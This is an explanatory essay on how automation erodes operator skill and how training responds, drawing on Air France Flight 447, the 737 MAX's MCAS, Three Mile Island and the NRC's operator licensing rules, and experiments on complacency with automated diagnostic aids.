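France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders from Air France Flight 447 after a two-year search of the Atlantic seabed. The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) reconstructs the flight from their data.

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May with three pilots. Shortly after 2 a.m. GMT the captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. The autopilot was holding the aircraft level at 35,000 feet, and another system was adjusting the engines. The flight computers also prevented the pilots from raising the nose far enough to stall. In a stall, the air meets the wings at too steep an angle and they lose much of their lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

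At 2.10, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the small tubes used to measure airspeed. The computers detected that the airspeed readings disagreed and disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust, and stall protection was lost. The co-pilot who took the controls was the least experienced of the three pilots. He needed only to hold a suitable nose angle and thrust until the readings recovered, which took about a minute at most. Instead he raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed.

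His colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but then the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

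The cockpit displays and warnings made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message about it. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, vanished and reappeared, and at times it indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The computers also rejected readings of the wings' angle to the air when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, which silenced the stall warning. At least twice, the pilot lowered the nose, the warning restarted, and he brought the nose back up.

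### What the crew had practised

Each of the three pilots had done one A330 simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the previous 15 months. It had little in common with what happened over the Atlantic:

| | Simulator exercise | Flight 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase of flight | Climb just after take-off | Cruise at 35,000 feet |
| Stall protection | Working | Lost |
| Alarms | None | Autopilot disconnection, stall warnings and a stream of messages |
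| Pilots' expectations | They knew the scenario | The failure surprised them |

Air France's choice of take-off was sensible because trainers cannot rehearse a failure in every phase of flight, and a mistake near the ground leaves the least time to recover. But thrust and nose angles that work at low altitude can cause a stall in the thin air at 38,000 feet. BEA thought the pilot flying might have remembered 12.5 degrees, a nose angle from the stall-warning procedure for take-off, and tried to maintain it. If so, he was applying a drill learned for another situation. The recorders cannot show what he was thinking, and the flight director may have indicated a similar angle.

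The two co-pilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they first qualified on an Airbus. Those sessions took place at about 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew the warning was coming. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, and ordinary flights gave them no chance to learn. In the previous six months, the pilot flying had logged 368 hours, with 18 take-offs and 16 landings. If he flew by hand for five minutes around each one, his total was:

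34 × 5 minutes = 170 minutes, or about 2.8 hours

That is less than 1 percent of his flying time. The five minutes is an assumption, but even 20 minutes each time would be only about 3 percent.

Other crews had also struggled with this failure. Investigators compared reports and statements from crews in 17 similar events and found that the crews had rarely used the unreliable-airspeed procedure. Some crews said they could not tell which procedure to choose among so many warnings. Many thought the stall warning was inconsistent with what they saw.

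Air France's pilots had reported nine such incidents between May 2008 and March 2009, and the airline found six more after the accident. Two of the captains had warned how destabilising the failure could be. The airline and Airbus concentrated on replacing the probes. They assumed the existing procedure was controlling the risk because no aircraft had strayed far from its path, but crews were hardly using the procedure.

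Those crews survived without following the procedure, so failing to follow it does not by itself explain the crash. Flight 447 differed because the pilot kept raising the nose. This suggests that practicing gentle hand flying at altitude might have helped more than rereading the checklist.

### What the investigators and the courts concluded

BEA asked the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to require pilots to regularly practice flying by hand near a stall and recovering from one, including at high altitude. It also wanted trainers to surprise pilots, because crews knew the existing exercises well and trainers could not see how crews would react to the unexpected. It recommended better simulators, common standards for instructors, and practical exercises to check that pilots understood the physics they had learned in class. It also wanted clearer rules on which co-pilot could stand in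 for the captain, and changes to the warnings and the flight director.

Air France had already added a simulator session in summer 2009. Crews practised handling the loss of airspeed readings in cruise as well as at take-off, flew at high altitude without the normal protections, and landed without airspeed readings.

In May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), Air France was negligent because its training for this failure was missing or unsuitable and it had made too little use of its crews' earlier reports. The court found that Airbus had underestimated the danger and was slow to inform airlines. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident.

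Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that both companies planned to appeal. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023 because prosecutors had not proved that negligence caused the crash. It is also hard to prove that inadequate training caused it. The exercise clearly did not match the failure, but nobody can know whether a better one would have changed what this pilot did.

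### What pilots forget

Skill decay affects some parts of flying more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator with different combinations of automation switched on. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours' experience. The researchers recorded an error when a pilot was more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude.

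The 16 pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them ever practised at work. They could still tune the old radio equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who cannot land must abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and only one completed the task without an error.

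About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56), and mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 percent of the variation in errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who follow the computer's work closely keep their skills. But the study had 16 pilots and no earlier measurements, so it is also possible that weaker navigators find the computer's work harder to follow.

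The pilots then had to deal with three faulty instruments. The researchers had secretly disabled the system that would normally have alerted them:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings | 100% | 94% | 94% |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, so vigilance was not the main difficulty, but many kept following the faulty instrument. When the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Fourteen of them responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, which the pilot of Flight 447 did not do, but only five added thrust.

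This test was harder than most real emergencies because the second pilot in the simulator had been told not to offer advice. It was also easier in one way, because people in an experiment expect something to happen.

*Flying the Needles* (2016) gives a less reassuring picture of hand flying. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots, who flew a landing approach by hand without the flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible because Casner's team counted only large deviations, while this one measured small ones. A pilot can lose some smoothness and still stay within safe limits. Short-haul pilots use autopilots too, so the result mainly shows the value of recent landings and does not isolate the effect of automation.

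Casner and colleagues warn that their findings apply to people who first mastered hand flying. All 16 pilots had trained extensively without an autopilot or flight director. Recruits who learned mostly with automation may have less skill to retain, as Bainbridge feared for process plant operators.

### Familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's training sessions at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the faults no better than the others. The researchers suspected that airlines were repeating a few familiar failures in these sessions.

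An earlier experiment by Casner and two airline pilots supports that suspicion. They gave 18 Boeing 747 pilots emergencies that matched those in their training. The pilots responded promptly and mostly correctly when the emergencies came in the usual way, but their responses were less suitable and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. They had learned to respond to the instructor's cue better than they had learned to recognise the emergency.

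In the Netherlands, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) asked airline pilots to recover from a stall in a moving simulator, sometimes with warning and sometimes as a surprise. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them. One pilot told the researchers that he had a different "mental image" of the coming task and had to change his frame of mind quickly (PsyPost, 2018). Landman described skills as brittle if pilots practise them only in predictable scenarios. According to a comment in Inside Science, pilots can often guess what a simulator session will include because sessions follow a pattern.

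In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested whether unpredictable and varied training helps airline pilots handle unexpected problems. Two groups of pilots practised handling an aircraft with control problems. One group knew which problem was coming and met little variety, while the other had to work out a changing series of problems. When both groups then faced an unexpected new problem, the pilots with the unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively.

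*Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, reports that 21 pilots took part and that each group had half an hour of simulated flying. It is encouraging that so little training made a difference, but the groups were small, and the experiment did not test whether the benefit lasts through the months between simulator sessions. Landman said it was still unclear how much surprise or stress trainers should use.

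### The function that 737 MAX pilots did not know about

The crew of Flight 447 had trained for a different version of their emergency. The pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had no training in MCAS, an automatic function that contributed to two crashes, and their manuals did not describe it. MCAS was software that pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail when a single sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall.

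In October 2018, a faulty reading activated MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The same kind of fault contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash in March 2019 that killed 157 people.

Boeing had a commercial reason to present the MAX as an aircraft that 737 pilots already knew how to fly. Under its 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the company had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous model. CBS News put the possible cost at up to $400 million.

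The US House Transportation Committee traced how Boeing played down MCAS. In 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. According to an email about the plan, if Boeing emphasised a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact." On the morning of 30 March 2016, managers approved a redesign that let MCAS activate at lower speeds and move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

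Boeing also had evidence that some pilots might not react in time. In its tests, a pilot typically responded to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, but a response of more than ten seconds was "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this result repeatedly from 2015 to 2018 but never gave it to the FAA. Bainbridge had warned against relying on operators to deal with failures that develop within seconds, but Boeing relied on pilots to do so even though they did not know the function existed.

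Training would have improved the Lion Air crew's chances, but a safer MCAS design would have been a better remedy. Boeing told airlines about MCAS after that crash, but a second crash still followed. Boeing had already built a safer version for a military tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the tail surface only once per activation, and let pilots switch it off by pulling back on the stick. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned the airliner's version to compare two sensors. In January 2020 it also dropped its opposition to simulator training for MAX pilots, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

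### How airlines train pilots now

Under the standard US rules, captains have a simulator check or training session every six months and co-pilots at least once a year. European airlines normally check all their pilots every six months. A check includes standard emergencies such as an engine failure at take-off. This keeps vital procedures fresh, but pilots know roughly what to expect.

US airlines can instead design their own programme under the Advanced Qualification Program. FAA (2022) guidance on it encourages new methods of instruction and evaluation and covers the performance of whole crews as well as individuals. Since new rules came in after 2020, European airlines have had a similar option called evidence-based training, which uses accident reports and data from ordinary flights to choose what pilots practise. A session starts with a realistic flight that shows the instructor what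 each pilot needs. The crew then practises manoeuvres and more varied scenarios, and the instructor grades broad abilities such as decision-making and hand flying, as well as individual procedures. This approach makes it easier to vary emergencies, but instructors have to agree on what counts as good judgement, which Patriot's experts found difficult.

Both regulators also require upset recovery training, which teaches pilots to regain control of an aircraft that is stalling or at a dangerous angle. The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) required US airlines to add full stalls, upsets and hand flying without reliable airspeed readings to their simulator training by 2019. European airlines have had to include upset training in their recurrent programmes since 2016. Since December 2019, Europe has required new commercial pilots to take at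 least three hours of upset training in a real aeroplane, where they feel forces that a simulator cannot fully reproduce.

Regulators have done less to make pilots fly by hand on ordinary trips. In April 2015 an advisory committee on airline training, the ACT ARC, proposed in *Recommendation 15-5* better training in hand flying, in keeping track of what the automation is doing, and in monitoring. The FAA's current guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), came more than seven years later and recommends that airlines have a policy on hand flying and train for it. AVweb's *FAA Urges More Stick Time For Airline, Charter Pilots* reports that the draft encouraged airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand on regular flights. None of this is binding, so how much a pilot flies by hand depends largely on the airline and on personal choice. Of Casner's 16 pilots, 11 at least sometimes flew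 with the autopilot off, but most of those 11 kept the flight director on and followed its instructions instead of working out the flight path themselves.

Airlines now explicitly teach monitoring as a duty, and many call the second pilot the "pilot monitoring" instead of the "pilot not flying". Training covers when to put other tasks aside, what to check, and how to speak up when the aircraft departs from its planned path. On Flight 447 the second pilot noticed the climb and spoke up, but did not insist. Monitoring training can teach pilots to insist, although Casner and colleagues doubted how far anyone can improve people's attention to a system that seldom fails.

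These changes address most of the gaps in the Flight 447 crew's training. But losing airspeed readings at high altitude could become a familiar exercise, and the next crew may face a failure that nobody has rehearsed. Evidence-based training and surprise exercises should help, though the evidence so far comes from short simulator experiments, not accident records.

### Whether some skill loss is an acceptable price

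Flying became much safer while automation spread. The Senate Commerce Committee cites FAA figures showing that US airline deaths per passenger fell by 95 percent in the 20 years before 2018. If automation prevents far more accidents than the decline in pilots' manual flying skills causes, passengers are better off with automation despite that decline.

This is a good argument for keeping autopilots but a weak one for neglecting practice. Airlines kept sending pilots to simulators throughout those years, so the figures cannot show what would have happened without the training. Aircraft, engines, collision warnings and air traffic control also improved, and the overall fall does not show how much each contributed. An airline can have both autopilots and well-practised pilots, but it has to decide whether more practice is worth the cost.

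When accidents are this rare, a few failed handovers weigh heavily. In 2017 the world's scheduled airlines carried 4.1 billion passengers and had 12.2 deaths per billion:

4.1 × 12.2 ≈ 50 deaths

Flight 447 alone killed more than four times that number, and the two MAX crashes together killed nearly seven times as many. The comparison exaggerates the typical share, because pilot skill was only one factor in these crashes and 2017 was the safest year on record. It still shows that preparing crews for rare failures can have a large benefit even when the average is low.

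Practising hand flying also has drawbacks. When pilots in Casner's simulator flew by hand with the flight director on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets after abandoning a landing. A crowded airport in bad weather is a poor place to practise, so airlines have reason to limit hand flying to quiet conditions and do the rest of the practice in simulators.

Airlines can accept more loss in some skills than in others. A long-haul pilot may track the runway a little less smoothly than a short-haul colleague, but every pilot should be able to work out which instrument is wrong and hold the aircraft steady for a minute without airspeed readings. Ordinary flights give pilots the least practice in those last two skills.

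## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island

Nuclear operators get even less hands-on practice than airline pilots. A large reactor can run at constant power for more than a year between refuellings. Automatic systems shut it down and start extra cooling in an emergency. On 28 March 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, those systems started the extra cooling, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and reduced the cooling. About half the core melted. Little radiation escaped, but the owner lost a nearly new reactor. The American nuclear industry rebuilt its training after the accident. The sociologist Charles Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on the case.

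### Training before the accident

In the 1970s a US reactor operator needed a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, but no education beyond high school. Many recruits had run reactors in the Navy. The power company taught operators about its plant and sent them on short simulator courses, often at the reactor's manufacturer, where the controls did not match those at their plant. Trainers concentrated on large, sudden pipe breaks and gave slow leaks much less attention.

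Trainers also taught operators never to let the pressurizer fill with water. The pressurizer is a tall tank connected to the reactor's cooling circuit, and it normally holds water with a cushion of steam above it. Without that cushion, a small disturbance can cause a damaging jump in pressure. Operators also used the water level in the pressurizer to judge whether the whole circuit was full, because the reactor itself had no water gauge.

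### What the operators saw

President Carter appointed a 12-member panel under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission's *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) reconstructs the night from plant records and testimony.

At 4 a.m. the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, so the generators could no longer carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down, all within eight seconds. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, which showed only that the system had sent the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

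More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. Backup pumps started, but someone had left two valves shut, so no water reached the steam generators until an operator noticed them eight minutes later. Meanwhile, emergency pumps automatically began forcing about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators saw the level in the pressurizer climbing and remembered the rule. Less than five minutes into the accident, they shut down one emergency pump and throttled the other.

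The level was rising because the reactor was losing water. With the valve open, pressure fell until water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer. The operators could have detected this from two other readings, pressure and temperature:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − actual temperature

At the plant's normal pressure of about 2,150 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 647°F. Within about six minutes, the pressure had fallen to around 1,350, where water boils at about 583°F. The water was roughly that hot, so there was no margin between its temperature and the boiling point. But no instrument displayed this margin, and nobody had taught the crew to calculate it in an emergency.

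The crew also had a clue that the valve was stuck open. One of the plant's procedures treated a drain pipe temperature above 200°F as a sign that the valve was open, and the pipe reached about 285°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the crew had become used to a hot pipe. The shift supervisor later found readings of about 198°F in old logs.

More than an hour into the accident, the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping a mixture of steam and water. The operators turned them off to prevent damage, and the water covering the top of the core boiled away. Somebody closed a second valve behind the stuck one at 6.22 a.m. Accounts differ about whose idea it was, but one operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift. By then more than a third of the reactor's cooling water had escaped.

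The crew at Three Mile Island overrode an automatic system that was working correctly, so their error was not automation bias in the usual sense. They believed one indicator light and followed one drilled rule, and they used these to explain away all the other evidence.

### What the Kemeny Commission criticised

The commission found that the operators' training was "deficient and left them unprepared" for what happened. Physics Today quotes its judgement that the operators' actions turned an incident into a serious accident, but that poor training, unclear procedures and organisations' failure to learn lessons contributed to those actions.

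The manufacturer's simulator could not have prepared the crew because, according to the Kemeny Commission, it could not show the pressurizer level rising while the reactor's pressure fell, the combination that misled them. The licensing test was weak too, since a candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on their overall average. Time's *Energy* reports that the company's training met the NRC's standards, which the commission called "shallow".

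In September 1977, 18 months before the accident, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. They closed the second valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at low power, so it was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island. In *Three Mile Island* (1980), GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reviewed eight investigations and reported that the NRC had known about many of the underlying deficiencies for some time.

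### Simulators and procedures

The NRC and the industry changed the equipment and the training together. Plants installed a direct indicator of the relief valve's position and a display of the margin to boiling. Each shift gained a technical adviser with engineering training, whose job was to help the crew recognise and diagnose unusual conditions.

A 1987 rule gave plants until 1991 to provide a suitable simulator. Nearly all built or bought a copy of their own control room, known in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations as a "plant-referenced simulator". Crews could then practise with the same switches, alarms and gauges they used at work.

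The emergency procedures changed more fundamentally. Before 1979, a crew first had to decide which accident was happening and then open the procedure for it. If the diagnosis was wrong, the procedure was wrong too. The new procedures start from symptoms. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the crew checks six functions in order of importance:

1. The nuclear reaction has stopped.
2. The core is being cooled.
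3. The steam generators can carry heat away.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is intact.
6. The circuit holds the right amount of water.

If a function is failing, the crew acts to restore it and can look for the cause later. Before reducing emergency water, for example, operators have to check the margin to boiling, the pressure trend and the supply to the steam generators, as well as the pressurizer level. At Three Mile Island, the level was high, but pressure was falling and there was no margin to boiling left. A crew following these checks would have left the pumps running, even without knowing that a valve had stuck.

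Symptom-based procedures reduce the need for diagnosis but do not remove it. In a 1994 study for the NRC, Emilie Roth, Randall Mumaw and Paul Lewis examined how crews from two plants handled 38 simulated emergencies that the researchers had designed to be hard to understand. The crews followed their procedures, but in several cases they coped only because they also worked out what was happening and planned for things the procedures did not fully cover.

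### Examinations and practice

Plants now develop their courses through a "systems approach to training". They analyse the job, derive learning objectives from it, design the teaching around those objectives, test whether trainees have mastered them, and revise the course based on how trainees then perform at work. The last step was most obviously missing in 1979, when Davis-Besse's experience had changed nothing at Three Mile Island.

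An operator's licence lasts six years. The NRC gives and grades the first examination at existing plants. After the accident, it raised the overall pass mark from 70 to 80 percent and set a minimum of 70 percent for each section, so that candidates could no longer offset a failing mark on emergency procedures with higher marks in other sections. Licensed operators take a practical test every year and a written examination every two years. The requalification rule, which FindLaw reproduces, also lists exercises at the controls. The annual list includes a loss of cooling water and a loss of feedwater, the two faults of 1979, although a plant may substitute an approved programme of its own.

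The rules also address skill decay. An operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep a licence active. Anyone who falls short must spend 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning, including a complete tour of the plant and all the handover procedures (eCFR).

Many plants go well beyond these minimums by running five or six crews in rotation, with one always in training. With six crews, each operator gets:

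52 weeks ÷ 6 ≈ 8.7 weeks, or about 350 hours a year

This is far more training than the airlines' session every six months, though not all of it is in a simulator. It is also expensive, because the company has to employ an extra crew that does not run the plant while it trains.

### The industry's own inspector

In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in Atlanta, to inspect one another. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant, watching people work and comparing what they do with the industry's best practice. INPO then gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the grades, but it discusses them with the companies' chief executives.

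INPO also supports an accrediting board that reviews each plant's training programmes and can put poor programmes on probation. In its response to comments on new licensing rules, the NRC (2026) confirmed that it already accepts this accreditation for operator training. The arrangement brings in people who know the work, but it leaves much of the detailed checking to an organisation that the industry funds.

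### Whether the new training worked

The safety record of US nuclear plants improved greatly after Three Mile Island. No US commercial reactor core has melted since 1979. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 that a typical US plant had about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and none by 2010. The NRC's count of significant events per plant fell by more than 90 percent between the late 1980s and the early 2000s.

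Training did not cause all of the decline in automatic shutdowns, and probably not most of it. These shutdowns usually start with a fault in a pump, valve or control circuit. Plants replaced unreliable equipment and changed tests that had been causing shutdowns. Their owners had a commercial reason to do this, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut. Large companies with several reactors also took over many plants from smaller ones, and some weak plants closed. All these changes happened over the same years, and there was no comparison group of plants without them.

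The number of automatic shutdowns is also a poor measure of how well a crew would handle a serious accident, because it mostly reflects how often the crew is needed. When a plant with six crews had seven shutdowns a year, each crew handled more than one a year on average. With one shutdown every two years, each crew handles one about every 12 years. This is an example of Bainbridge's final irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training because operators so rarely have to step in.

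A second accident at Davis-Besse, in June 1985, gives more direct evidence. The plant lost its feedwater, and an operator pressed the wrong buttons, which cut off the backup supply as well. The relief valve stuck open again. This time an operator closed the valve behind it as a precaution, without knowing that it had stuck. Other staff ran to restart pumps by hand, and the crew restored the water in about 12 minutes, before the core was damaged. However, the supervisor had put off a drastic cooling method that the new procedures called for, because he expected the pumps to return. The crew handled a similar problem much better than the one at Three Mile Island had, but partly through improvisation and luck.

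Good operators also cannot make up for poor maintenance. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught it. There is good evidence that the changes after 1979 together made US plants safer, and fairly good evidence that simulators and symptom-based procedures fixed the particular mistakes of Three Mile Island. The evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from training.

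### Why companies kept paying for it

Army commanders had reasons to certify Patriot crews quickly. Nuclear companies have stronger reasons to train operators properly, because the NRC can keep a plant shut. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor did not restart until October 1985.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In early 1988 it took its complaints to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left. The plant stayed shut until 1989. The operators held valid licences, so the case also shows that a licence is weak evidence that an operator will stay alert on a quiet night shift.

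Insurance gives each company a financial interest in how well the others run their plants. If the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own cover, federal law makes the owners of every large US reactor contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor at the rate set in 2023. The companies also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and requires INPO membership. It considers INPO's grades when setting premiums, so a badly run plant costs its owner money even before an accident.

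Plant owners also fear the public and political reaction, since an accident at one plant could lead to new rules or closures at all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. These incentives are unusual because they depend on a small number of owners, a regulator that can stop their income, and an accident that everyone remembers.

### Reactors that may not need their operators

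Developers of new reactors argue that the system built after 1979 suits plants where operators matter to safety, and that operators do not matter to safety in their plants. Some designs rely on natural circulation or on the physics of the fuel to cool the reactor if everything else fails. An executive order of 2025 told the NRC to modernise its rules, and in March 2026 the agency issued Part 53, a new set of licensing rules that it had been developing for several years. Part 53 is optional and took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*.

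The NRC's new Part 53 rules allow smaller crews and less extensive licensing. The older rules set a minimum number of licensed operators per shift, and K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that a company wanting fewer needed an exemption. Under Part 53, the company proposes a staffing plan based on its own analysis, and the NRC decides whether to approve it.

Licensing depends on whether the plant needs people to control an accident. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* describes a new category, the "self-reliant-mitigation facility", whose design must meet the safety criteria without relying on human action. Its staff are "generally licensed" operators, who hold a licence automatically once they have the job and complete the plant's approved programme.

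| | Existing plants | Part 53 plants that rely on operators | Part 53 self-reliant plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Individual | Individual | General, with no application |
| First examination | NRC gives and grades it | Plant gives and grades it; NRC approves it beforehand | Plant gives and grades it under an approved programme |
| Full re-examination | At least every two years | At least every two years | At an interval the plant proposes |
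| Medical requirements for the licence | Yes | Yes | No |

The NRC estimated that a plant with generally licensed operators would save about $2 million compared with one using individually licensed staff, but the plant must still train its operators systematically. eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires them to practise at the real controls or on a suitable simulator, and bars anyone who fails a re-examination from working until they have retrained and passed.

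New York's state energy agency objected to the new class. It wanted these operators to hold the same kind of licence as others and meet similar medical standards. It also worried that separate staffing plans for each plant would make it harder for states and the public to understand and challenge the rules. The NRC replied that operators with minimal effect on safety need less oversight, and that each plant's approved staffing plan would be public.

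Industry groups wanted looser rules. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, proposed that a plant should qualify if it could go 72 hours without human action. Shepherd Power, a developer, called the simulator requirements too burdensome for operators with no safety role. The NRC rejected both proposals. It said a fixed time limit was arbitrary and that the test should be whether the plant reaches a safe end state without help. It also refused to let plants certify operators entirely by themselves, saying federal law does not allow it.

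Three Mile Island partly supports the developers' position. The emergency pumps would probably have saved the core if nobody had touched them, so a plant designed to stay safe despite operator errors and equipment failures could be safer than one that depends on good training. Bainbridge also preferred reliable automatic protection where people could not respond well. If the NRC has judged a design correctly, a second medical examination or a federally graded test would add very little.

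But the case for fewer safeguards depends on an analysis that engineers complete before the reactor has a long operating record. Analysts before 1979 also thought they knew which accidents mattered, and they paid too little attention to small leaks. The NRC has kept some protection against such a mistake. At every Part 53 plant, a licensed operator must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working. The crew must also be able to reach someone with engineering expertise, who may be off-site, when training and procedures do not cover an event. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted to drop the requirement that this person have a four-year degree, but the NRC kept it.

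The rules on practice are weaker. Generally licensed operators are allowed to maintain their proficiency on a simulator alone, while individually licensed operators are not. This is reasonable if the operators will never be needed. But if the analysis is wrong, the people on duty will probably have less experience of the real plant than any earlier generation of operators.

The financial incentives may also be weaker. Reactors below 100 megawatts have traditionally been exempt from the shared accident payments, and many of the smallest new designs are below that size. Their owners would still face NRC regulation and the anger of the rest of the industry, but they would not have to pay for an accident at another owner's reactor in the same way.

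In September 2026 the NRC proposed a wider overhaul that would also cover existing plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the overhaul would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff". Existing plants still depend on their operators in an emergency, so the NRC would need a different justification for relaxing requirements there.

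## Experiments that train people on the failures of automation

In a laboratory, researchers can isolate the effect of training by changing only the training, which they can't do with the safety record of nuclear plants. They give people a computer aid that is usually right, prepare some of them for its mistakes, and count how many people catch the next mistake. Airports do something similar with screeners on the job by projecting pictures of weapons onto X-ray images of real bags.

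### A spacecraft with a fallible adviser

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran a series of these experiments on a simulated spacecraft. Five automatic subsystems keep cabin conditions such as oxygen and pressure within limits. Occasionally a valve blocks, a tank leaks or a sensor fails. An automated aid then raises an alarm, displays a diagnosis and recommends a repair, and the operator decides whether to accept the diagnosis.

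To check the diagnosis, the operator has to click on a tank, flow meter or graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers can measure complacency directly by comparing the readings the operator opened with those needed to confirm the diagnosis. The operator also has to record one reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appears, so checking competes with other work.

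Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a process-control simulation to test whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one. They divided 24 people into two groups. During training, one group received wrong diagnoses from an automated aid, while the other was only told that the aid might fail. Afterwards, the group that had received wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of the relevant information before accepting the aid's advice.

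When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, some participants still followed it. They tended to be the people who had been checking least, although some people who checked too little avoided the error. *Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that in this experiment and two related ones, between 20 and 75 percent of participants followed an unexpected wrong diagnosis. Up to half of those who followed it had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

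Bahner, Hüper and Manzey concluded that experience of failures reduces complacency but may not remove it. They reported that people with this experience checked more, which does not necessarily mean that they caught more mistakes.

The three researchers had also noted a limit to the effect in a 2006 conference paper. People who had met wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but they monitored the system no more than other people did when the aid indicated no fault. They had learned to doubt the aid's diagnoses but still assumed that it would raise an alarm if something was wrong.

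### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this limit directly in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by training people on missed alarms instead. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students learned to find and manage faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day, they were warned that the aid could fail and that they should check it, and then practised with it on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid gave no alarm for two of the faults, and an experimenter made sure they found out. Its diagnoses were always correct.

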